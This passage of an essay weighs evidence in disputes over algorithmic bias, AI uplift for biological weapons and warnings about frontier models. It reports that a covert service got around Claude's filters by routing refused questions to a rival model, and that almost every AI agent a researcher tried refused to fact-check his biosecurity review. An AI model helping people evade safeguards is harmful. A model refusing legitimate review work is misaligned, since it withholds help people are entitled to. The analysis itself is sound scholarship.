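Wood also wrote that the researchers had used an outdated version, since Amazon had made large improvements in November. Amazon had since run its own test on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. That may well be true, but readers couldn't check it. The post didn't include the images or separate results for the women in each group, and the dispute was about dark-skinned women. The complaint about old versions would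 also rule out almost any outside test, because a careful study takes months to publish and a company can update its product in the meantime.

In April 2019 a group of AI researchers published a letter defending the audit and asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police. There were 26 of them, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS. The researchers accused Wood and a colleague of having "misrepresented the technical details", according to Make Tech Easier. They also said they were disappointed by Amazon's response to "peer-reviewed research findings", according to Quartz's *AI experts are calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition*.

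The letter added authority more than evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had already been asking for an end to police use of the technology. In *ACLU Comment on Letter from Top A.I. Experts*, the ACLU of Northern California welcomes the researchers as a "uniquely authoritative voice". The ACLU normally speaks for people under surveillance, but it was now relying on the technical competence of researchers who included a Turing Award winner, which Amazon couldn't easily dispute. Amazon could have pointed out that some signatories worked for competitors, as Metz and Singer report in *AI experts question Amazon’s facial-recognition technology* that they included experts at Google, Facebook and Microsoft.

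One of the letter's better arguments required no expertise in AI. Amazon advised police to act only on matches with at least 99% confidence, but no rule required them to do so.

### The government's test

In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a public body, published *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), which tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers. NIST had photographs that a university researcher would struggle to obtain, including an FBI collection of 1.6 million mugshots.

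When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, most algorithms made more false matches for some groups than for others. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. In searches of the mugshots for one face, NIST found higher rates of false matches for African American women, which could lead police to accuse the wrong person. Some algorithms did not have this problem, and the fairest were also among the most accurate.

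Both sides said the NIST report proved them right. Buolamwini, quoted in Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*, called it "a comprehensive rebuttal" of vendors who had denied the problem. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) looked at the 17 most accurate algorithms for comparing two photographs. When the algorithms were set to make one false match in 10,000 comparisons of white men, more than half made no more than three in 10,000 for Black men, Asian men and white women. That is up to three times the rate for white men, though both rates are low.

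These readings are compatible. Many products on sale performed much worse for some groups, and the best ones showed that developers could avoid most of the difference. ITIF's point is useful to a police force choosing software, but it doesn't help someone who was arrested because a force chose badly.

NIST's report couldn't settle the argument about Rekognition because Amazon had not submitted the software. NIST was independent and had a million mugshots for testing, but it relied on developers to hand over their software and could not make them take part. Wood had written that nobody could download Rekognition and test it outside Amazon's own servers.

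In June 2020, during nationwide protests over racism and policing, IBM left the facial recognition market. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until Congress had passed a law, and Amazon announced a pause of at least a year. The audits may have contributed to these decisions, but the debate was no longer mainly about accuracy. Some campaigners opposed police facial recognition however well it worked, and a program that identifies Black women more accurately also makes them easier to track.

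### Amsterdam's fair algorithm

The American disputes leave open whether a developer with all the data and good intentions could have avoided the problem. Amsterdam tried to avoid it when developing Smart Check, an algorithm to choose which welfare applications city staff should investigate for errors or fraud. In June 2025 Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published a joint account of the project, for which the city had given access to its files.

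Dutch officials had good reason to be careful, because the tax authority had falsely accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and in 2020 a court had stopped SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. Amsterdam left nationality and other sensitive characteristics out of its model, chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect, and asked outside experts for criticism. When the city tested for bias, it found that the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. Leaving nationality out had not prevented this, because other facts about a person can be related to nationality. The city then changed how much each past case counted in training, which largely closed the gap on the data it had.

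The council of welfare recipients and advocates that advises the city opposed the project throughout. Its members objected to the city treating people as possible cheats because they had asked for help. Making the errors more equal does not address this objection, because a city can spread unjustified investigations evenly and still carry out too many. Applicants who have been investigated know better than a data scientist how an investigation harms them.

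Amsterdam went ahead with a pilot on real applications in 2023. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often. It was also no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city cancelled the project.

The council got the result it wanted, but apparently because the pilot went badly, not because the city accepted its argument. Officials had treated bias and poor performance as reasons to stop, and the pilot showed both. If the model had worked as they hoped, the project would probably have continued, even though the council's objection would have been just as strong.

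The pilot also shows the limits of inside data. Amsterdam had the model, the training records and the power to run any test it wanted, but did not foresee how the model would behave on new applicants. Outsiders could not have found the reversal alone, because finding it required the outcome of each investigation together with the applicant's sex and nationality. The public knows about it because the city measured the result and let reporters see it.

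### Evidence that only the developer has

Outsiders could measure a system's errors wherever they could get its answers and check them against the truth, but explaining those errors was much harder. ProPublica measured errors using arrest records, and Buolamwini and Gebru used portraits.

*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* tried to work out the COMPAS formula from Florida's public data. It concluded that a defendant's age affects the score differently from how Northpointe had described, and that after accounting for this, the score need not depend on race. That conclusion seems to weaken ProPublica's finding that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score even after adjusting for age, sex and criminal record. It does not affect the unequal false positive rates, which can be calculated without the formula. The same study suggested that many individual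 scores were wrong, but a defendant would have trouble proving an error without knowing how the program should have calculated the score.

Secrecy also makes critics look less competent than they are. In 2018 a paper in *Science Advances* described COMPAS as using 137 inputs. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* calls this highly misleading, because the great majority of the 137 play no part in the risk score. *Machine Bias* had also said the scores came from 137 questions. The company was presumably right about its own product, but it was correcting outsiders for misdescribing something it had refused to show them, so such mistakes are poor grounds for denying anyone a hearing.

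The same difficulty is more severe in a current dispute over hiring software. Derek Mobley, an American who was in his forties when he began applying, says he sought more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's software and was rejected every time. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says that employers make the decisions. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after Mobley had applied. The timing suggests that a machine rejected him, but it doesn't show whether his age was a factor.

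To find out, someone would have to compare how the software treated older and younger applicants with similar qualifications across many employers. ProPublica could request such records from a sheriff, but private employers don't have to give them to journalists. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records, though most rejected applicants will never sue.

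A person with a complaint like Mobley's can't reasonably be expected to prove it before anyone replies. He has shown too little to establish discrimination, and Workday or its customers hold the figures that would support or refute him. Amazon likewise held the figures needed to check its statement that its new version treated all groups equally. A developer that wants people to believe such a statement can publish the error rates for each group, say which version and confidence threshold it used, and let someone else repeat the test. Amazon could do all of this without revealing its code. If a developer refuses, the missing figures are not evidence against the critic.

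## Who can check evidence that is dangerous to publish? Disputes over AI and biological weapons

Amazon could have published its evidence about Rekognition and let someone else repeat the test. Doing this is riskier when the claim is that a chatbot can help someone make a biological weapon, because the best proof would be the chatbot's answers, which would be as useful to an attacker as to a critic. Biosecurity researchers, who study how to prevent biological attacks and accidents, call such material an information hazard.

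These disputes are mostly about uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet. A model that repeats a textbook gives little uplift to someone who can find the textbook online. To measure uplift, researchers usually give one group a model and the internet and another group only the internet, then compare the results.

A company can withhold its evidence whether it claims that a model is safe or dangerous enough to restrict. To test either claim, an outsider may need the model without its safeguards, many volunteers and sometimes a laboratory. Even checking a literature review can be difficult. Turner (2026), who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, asked AI agents to check the facts in his review, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, against its sources. Nearly every model he tried eventually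 refused because of the subject, so he checked the paper himself.

### Asilomar and Cambridge

Biologists had a related problem in the 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different species. Nobody knew whether bacteria carrying this recombinant DNA could cause disease if they escaped. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone some of the experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next.

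Participants agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The precautions included sealed work areas and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They put off the experiments they considered most dangerous. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules along these lines for the researchers it funded.

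A few lawyers spoke at Asilomar and journalists reported on it, but the scientists made the decisions. The scientists who organised the meeting wanted to discuss accidents, and left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. A few months later Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed the pause and lifted it.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave the decision to residents who did not work with recombinant DNA. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments at the second-highest of four levels of containment. Some of its own biologists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, took up their cause. The city council asked for a pause while a board of residents studied the danger. A businessman and former mayor chaired the board, and the other members included an engineer, a doctor and a nurse.

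The board spent about four months on the question, heard scientists from both sides and staged a mock trial in which the two sides argued against each other. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH rules and some extra local ones, with a city committee to oversee the work. The council made the recommendations law the following month.

Many scientists, who had expected a ban, praised the board's report. People who favour public participation still cite it as proof that ordinary residents can master a technical subject. Critics point out that the city had asked only about health risks, not whether anyone should be redesigning living things at all. The board also started from rules that scientists had largely written. Recombinant DNA research has since become routine without causing the epidemics people feared, so allowing it was probably right, but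 a much less informed board could have reached the same answer by luck.

Cambridge's residents were worried about accidents, and publishing the details of an experiment doesn't make an accident more likely, so their witnesses could tell them everything. A similar board on AI and biological weapons would have to hear some of the evidence in private or trust somebody's summary of it.

### Early warnings and null results

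The first warnings about chatbots and biological weapons rested on very little evidence. In 2023, Soice and colleagues asked three small groups of students with no scientific training to plan an attack with the help of chatbots. The researchers concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but they had no comparison group using only the internet.

Two larger studies in 2024 added that comparison. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had 45 people with varied experience of biology and language models draw up plans. Groups with a model didn't score significantly higher than groups without one. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 100 people, half biologists with PhDs and half students, and found no statistically significant uplift either.

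In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (December 2024) reviewed this work and concluded that the evidence did not support the popular fears about AI and biological weapons. They argued that information is only an early step. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and then has to release the biological agent. No study had tested whether better information from a model made these later steps more likely to succeed. They recommended studying the whole chain of steps and paying more attention to AI tools built specifically for biology.

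They also complained about secrecy. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without giving the number of participants or saying whether the result was statistically significant. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had taken part in both the RAND and the OpenAI studies, so the two were less independent of each other than they looked.

This critique was fair about the warnings but gave too much weight to the null results. A study of 45 people can easily miss a real effect, so failing to find uplift is weak evidence that there is none. Peppin and colleagues acknowledged the small samples, yet concluded that current models did not "meaningfully increase the risk" of an attack. They were also writing about models that developers soon replaced.

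The developers changed their position within months. By April 2025 OpenAI was describing its models as close to "high risk", according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop biological weapons. Anthropic called the protections a precaution and had not shown that the model was dangerous.

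In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, the research group Epoch AI thought Anthropic's precaution largely justified, even though the companies' tests gave no strong evidence that amateurs could build a weapon with a model's help. The tests mostly left out the physical work, where sceptics expect amateurs to fail. Many companies also disclosed too little about their methods for outsiders to tell what the tests measured. Epoch AI allowed that some of this secrecy might be meant to keep dangerous information from spreading, but doubted that this fully explained it.

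### Beginners in a laboratory

By 2025 both sides wanted to put beginners in a real laboratory and see whether a large language model (LLM) helped them. Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, ran the experiment that summer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Each person worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a set of goals, but no instructions for reaching them. The model group could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally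 block dangerous questions switched off.

Together, the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the product was harmless. The researchers could therefore publish their design, register their analysis in advance and let others examine what went wrong, without revealing how to make a weapon. But anyone who uses the result has to judge how closely the harmless task resembles the dangerous one.

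Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). If the models made no difference, a result at least this good for the model group would occur about 76% of the time (P = 0.759). The trial therefore found no sign that models helped beginners complete the whole process.

This doesn't show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The results are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it would be without them to models multiplying it by 2.6. A larger share of the model group succeeded in four of the five separate tasks. In growing cells, the difference was 69% to 55%, just short of statistical significance. The researchers also broke the work into 22 steps, and the model group was ahead at 21 of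 them.

Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a language model made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That is a reasonable best guess, but they chose this analysis after seeing the results, and the range includes no effect. Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the model group's opinion of the models fell over the weeks.

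### Beginners at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found much larger uplift in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. "Dual-use" knowledge can be used for good or harm, and "in silico" means on a computer. Beginners answered difficult biology questions or wrote programs, with some tasks taking up to 13 hours. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four question sets with expert scores, beginners with models did better than the experts, who worked without models and had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

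In this study, only ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, and another 47, who could program, typically did one long task each. Some of the question sets are private, which keeps the answers away from attackers and out of AI developers' training data but also stops a sceptic from repeating the whole study.

The models alone often scored higher than the beginners using them. The beginners were apparently ignoring good advice or asking poor questions, so practice could increase uplift even if the models stayed the same. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

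The two trials are compatible because answering a question about laboratory work is easier than doing the work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Someone who cites only the fourfold gain is probably overstating the danger from beginners, but citing only the failed laboratory trial ignores how quickly the knowledge barrier has fallen.

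### What the forecasters expected

Before Active Site announced its results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Some were experts in biosecurity or virology, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* The table gives each group's median prediction of how many beginners would complete the core tasks.

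| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. The virologists were the least accurate, although they knew the most about the work. The groups were small, and the difference between the virologists and everyone else could be due to chance.

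The virologists expected far too many beginners to succeed even without a model, perhaps because people who do something every day forget how hard it was to learn. But their estimate of how much models would help was closer than the superforecasters' to Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate, which was that models multiply the success rate by 1.4. The virologists expected a factor of about 1.3, while the superforecasters expected the rate to double. The virologists had what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise in virology, but the people who teach students may be the ones with the expertise to predict how they will cope.

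Parry and colleagues had also asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, nine raised it and the rest kept it the same. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the forecasters disagreed less than before. They had also seen each other's predictions, so some of them may have moved towards the group. Still, both worried and unworried people had accepted the trial's result as relevant before they knew what it would be, which is rare in arguments about AI risk.

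### What newer models have changed

The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and its results did not appear until February 2026. A co-author, writing for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The co-author proposes running such a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted.

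Nobody has yet published a repeat of the eight-week trial with 2026 models, but researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND have reexamined the original. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague (2026) read the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks.

One of the core tasks began at a computer, where participants chose materials from a list. Active Site had recorded 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, which suggested that poor manual skill was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several materials, of which only some were right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people who had the right materials and the right approach in their final attempt. The success rate of the physical work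 could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29).

Much of the bad advice had come from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial could therefore find more uplift, though some participants who failed would have made a different mistake later even with correct advice. Active Site's records made this correction possible, much as ProPublica's published data had let Barenstein find the error in its COMPAS figures.

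*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also cites work showing that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. This finding does not show how many beginners could follow the guidance.

Scientists at SecureBio think the physical barrier was never very high. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four others (2026) make this case in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people get from practice and can't easily learn from a text. Jia and colleagues draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to causing harm requires only basic laboratory skills. They can't fully demonstrate this without describing the route, which would help an attacker, so readers have to take part of the argument on the writers' authority.

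Public evidence gives some reason for doubt, because the virologists in the forecasting study also had long experience and greatly overestimated beginners. More than nine in ten participants failed in a well-stocked laboratory. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, or find a partner who already had the skills. Neither the trial nor the 60 years of experience shows how much difference these would make.

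### Uplift to people who are already skilled

Some critics think the beginners were the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that uplift to experts matters more and will come first. Most participants in the trial failed because they lacked manual skill. Trained biologists already have that skill, and they know enough to recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. But there are far fewer trained biologists than beginners, and they need less help.

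The early evidence fits this objection, though weakly. In OpenAI's 2024 study, access to the model raised the accuracy of the PhD biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In 2026 Anthropic reported a clearer result from a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with models scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable, and nobody tested them in a laboratory.

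A laboratory trial with experts would be much harder to run. The author who wrote for METR points out that experts are difficult to recruit and that success is hard to define when the task is to design something new. Researchers would also have to supervise work much closer to the real danger, and could publish less of it. Outsiders can therefore expect the least evidence about experts, the group whose uplift may matter most.

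Companies are meanwhile testing new models more ambitiously. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of one model before its release. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, checked the qualifications of everyone who registered, and got 527 usable teams of non-experts across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. So a large trial before release is possible, at least for work that people can do on paper.

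OpenAI tested whether GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, could predict the results of biology experiments. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) explains that the test used 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public. Using unpublished results makes the test better, because the model could not have seen them in training, but it also means that nobody else can repeat the test until the academics publish. Outsiders had the same difficulty when they examined Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace rare weapons expertise. Their *Review of the CB risk determination* had to rely on the evidence Anthropic had made public.

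### Anthropic's five cases

All of these studies measure what people could do with a model, not whether anyone is trying to do it. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published what it believed was the first evidence on that question from any company. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. The scientists, or the services through which they reached Claude, had evaded Anthropic's ban on users in certain countries.

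Two cases involved making viruses more dangerous. In one, in May, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter a virus so that it would spread more easily and escape the immune system. The applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a service that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. The service's developer had set it up to pass refused questions to a rival's model. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

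In the other case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. Filters limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that the models' help was mostly clerical.

The remaining three cases were harder to classify. One customer of a reseller had Claude write an entire grant application in about an hour, for a study of how a family of viruses evades the immune system. The plan was to weaken the virus. Another researcher built a catalogue of toxins and a tool for improving them, saying the aim was to find new painkillers and other medicines. The third user redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague.

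Anthropic described these people as working scientists and did not "assert that they intended harm". It said the cases were evidence of state-linked research with possible military uses, by scientists who go to some trouble to get access to American models, but not of an imminent threat.

### Who could check the cases

Two former officials read the report before its release, Volz wrote in the *New York Times* story *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Andrew Weber, who had overseen biological defence programmes at the Pentagon, saw "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. The microbiologist Susan Monarez, who briefly directed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the report supported fears that bad actors were covertly using AI to build pathogens.

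Both went further than Anthropic, whose head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. Weber and Monarez have relevant experience, and may know things about foreign weapons programmes that they can't discuss. But the story says they reviewed the report, and doesn't say whether they saw the conversations behind it. If they saw only the report, they were no better placed to check it than anyone who read it the next day.

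Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons policy at George Mason University, was more cautious. He told the physician and public-health writer Gounder (2026), for *Anthropic report*, that nobody could tell from the cases whether the research had any connection to a weapons programme. The pathogens cause disease naturally, so scientists have good reason to study them. A military institute may also study diseases to protect its soldiers, as the American military does. Getting around Anthropic's controls could be a sign of secrecy, he said, or of scientists wanting the best tools for their careers. Another expert, who asked not to be named, thought the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers wanting the help their American and European colleagues already had.

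Koblentz also said that to judge the case he would look at the researchers' publications, their institution and its links, who paid for the work, and whether the country had other signs of an active weapons programme. Almost none of this is dangerous biology. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries because exposure could harm scientists who may have done nothing wrong. That is a good reason, but it made the suspects' privacy the main obstacle to checking the report, and a rule about information hazards would not remove that obstacle.

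Anthropic disclosed more of the biology than it suggested. It wrote that it was withholding the specific biological agents, but its account names several viruses. Volz repeats that the company did not disclose the agents, then names one a few paragraphs later. Someone in the same field might work out who some of the scientists are. Those scientists could then face suspicion without having had a chance to reply, even though their reply could be the best evidence available.

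Readers could at least check whether the news coverage matched the report. The headline on the *New York Times* story and the subheading of Gounder's article both credit Anthropic with blocking the activity. Its filters blocked the first request and kept another researcher from using its strongest models. But they did not block the application Claude wrote in an hour, and the two toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered until Anthropic closed the accounts. The company said the filters had worked as intended, because it had designed them to stop beginners from making known weapons.

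The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina described the people in these five cases as "trying to use AI to do harm", in an article that Portside republished as *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026). Anthropic had said it could not assert that they were. Her stronger point was that Claude had sped up the acquisition of knowledge, but somebody would still have to do the physical work. That is less reassuring in these cases than it was for the undergraduates in the laboratory trial, because working scientists may already have the skill and the equipment.

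Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with finding and publishing the cases but objected that all of it had been voluntary, since no American policy requires anyone to assess frontier models for such dangers. He told Bettelheim and Owens (2026), for *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks. They also mention a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. The survey shows that the worry is common among people with relevant careers, but it adds no evidence about uplift, and the forecasting study is a reason to treat confident expert opinion on the subject with care.

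A better check would show the conversations and names to people who work for neither Anthropic nor the scientists it banned. Anthropic says it gave information about the grant application and the service behind it to government authorities and other AI companies, so some officials may already have enough to judge that case. They could publish their conclusion and reasons without identifying anyone. A small group of outside biologists with security clearance could do the same, and would have less reason than a government to see a rival country's research as a weapons programme.

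Some of the missing evidence could be published without revealing anything useful to an attacker. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found roughly 35 research projects. It said most were ordinary civilian science and some had notable potential for misuse, but it did not give the number in each group. Those two numbers would help readers judge how unusual the five cases were.

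Anthropic proposes to offer its most powerful biological tools only to users it can verify as legitimate, and Weber also wants to limit them to trusted researchers. Somebody would then have to decide whether a virologist at a state laboratory in a blocked country counts as trustworthy. A refusal might prevent a weapon, or it might delay a vaccine for a disease that is common there. Biologists can estimate both possibilities, but choosing between them is a political decision, and residents of a city like Cambridge could make it without reading any dangerous documents. For now, Anthropic makes that decision for its own models.

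## Do a speaker's interests discredit a warning? Disputes over frontier models

Readers of Anthropic's five cases can't see the conversations behind them, so many will ask what the company gained by publishing. People ask this about most warnings concerning frontier models because the dangers lie in the future or inside companies, which usually makes it easier to find out who pays a speaker than whether the speaker is right.

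### The parrots and the pause

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who had co-written *Gender Shades*, was co-leading Google's research team on AI ethics. She, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the ever larger language models that Google and its rivals were building. They argued that such models use a lot of energy and absorb prejudice from internet text that nobody has properly examined. They also argued that the models, like parrots, string words together without understanding them, relying on statistical patterns, and that readers may mistake the fluent result for thought.

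Google told its employees to withdraw the paper or remove their names. Gebru asked who had reviewed it and why they objected, and wrote that she would agree a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions. She also emailed colleagues to criticise the company's record on diversity. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said that she had resigned. He also said that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest.

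Google had a commercial reason to dislike the paper, but that doesn't affect whether Dean's last complaint was correct. Anyone can check the complaint by comparing the paper with the research he had in mind.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots* in its first footnote, and its signers included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. No laboratory paused, and *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that current systems are much more powerful than the original GPT-4.

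Gebru, Bender and their two co-authors replied within days. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as marking AI-generated content. But they accused FLI of spreading fear and hype about imaginary digital minds, and traced this to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for the harm their products were already causing.

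One of the co-authors, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that the letter set priorities that benefited FLI's supporters. Musk, one of those supporters, had given FLI $10 million in 2015. In the month of the letter he registered his own AI company, xAI, which would have had time to catch up during a pause. Max Tegmark, who runs FLI, answered that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. Musk's interest could explain why he signed, but not why Bengio and Russell did, since they were professors with no rival model to train.

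Two months later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CIO Dive counted more than 300 signers, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists three more of Anthropic's founders as signers.

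Critics could not plausibly accuse the heads of the leading companies of trying to catch up, so they proposed other motives. Some thought the companies wanted to make their products look powerful. Others suspected that the companies wanted rules too expensive for smaller competitors, since Altman had asked the US Senate two weeks earlier to require licenses for the most capable models.

Some evidence supports the first motive. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, many of whom admitted that they often exaggerated their promises slightly to win funding. But they also worried that hype would harm their research by making people expect or fear more than they could deliver. One side cited the AI boom as a reason to invent warnings, but CAIS said that the rush to adopt AI, and the rise in share prices when companies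 announced AI projects, made it hard to speak about severe risks.

### How much a motive should matter

A simple calculation with made-up numbers can show how a speaker's motive affects the value of a warning. Suppose someone thinks a particular danger has a 10% chance of being real. That is like drawing one danger at random from a list of 1,000, of which 100 are real.

| Source | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Correct warnings | False warnings | Chance the danger is real after a warning |
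|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat too ready to warn | 0.9 | 0.3 | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| Warns equally often either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 | 810 | 10% |
| Warns against its own interest | 0.5 | 0.02 | 50 | 18 | about 74% |

The last column is the number of correct warnings divided by all warnings. Bayes' rule gives the same result in a shorter form, where D means that the danger is real and W means that the source warns:

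$$\frac{P(D \mid W)}{P(\text{not } D \mid W)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(W \mid D)}{P(W \mid \text{not } D)}$$

The last fraction is 3 for the first source, 1 for the second and 25 for the third. A motive to warn matters because it raises the denominator, which is the chance that the source would have said the same thing if the danger weren't real.

In the second row, the speaker would have warned whether or not the danger was real, so the warning is worthless as evidence and the estimate stays at 10%. Anyone who concludes that the claim is false because the speaker profits from it has lowered the estimate without a reason. To justify lowering it, they would have to show that the speaker is more likely to warn when a danger is false than when it is real.

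The third source misses half of all real dangers, because people who stand to lose something by speaking often stay quiet. Its silence is therefore fairly weak evidence of safety, and lowers the estimated chance of danger only from 10% to about 5%. An AI company's employees may keep quiet because they see no danger or because they want to keep their jobs.

Several warnings are stronger evidence than one only if the speakers reached their views separately. Two independent sources of the first kind would raise the estimate to 50%. If three hundred people have read the same essays and sign the same sentence, the signatures after the first may add little evidence.

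The result of the arithmetic depends on the probabilities people put into it. Someone who distrusts Musk will put the chance of a false warning near 0.9, and someone who admires him will put it near zero. A speaker's record is a better guide than distrust or admiration. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that AI could enable people to create biological weapons within two to three years. That period has ended, and the laboratory evidence is mixed enough that both his supporters and his critics can cite it.

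Few speakers in these disputes clearly belong in the third row. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, comes close. He left Google a few weeks before signing the CAIS statement, saying he wanted to discuss the dangers without having to consider the effect on the company. He was 75 and famous, though, so he had less to lose by leaving than a junior engineer would have.

### The warnings of September 2026

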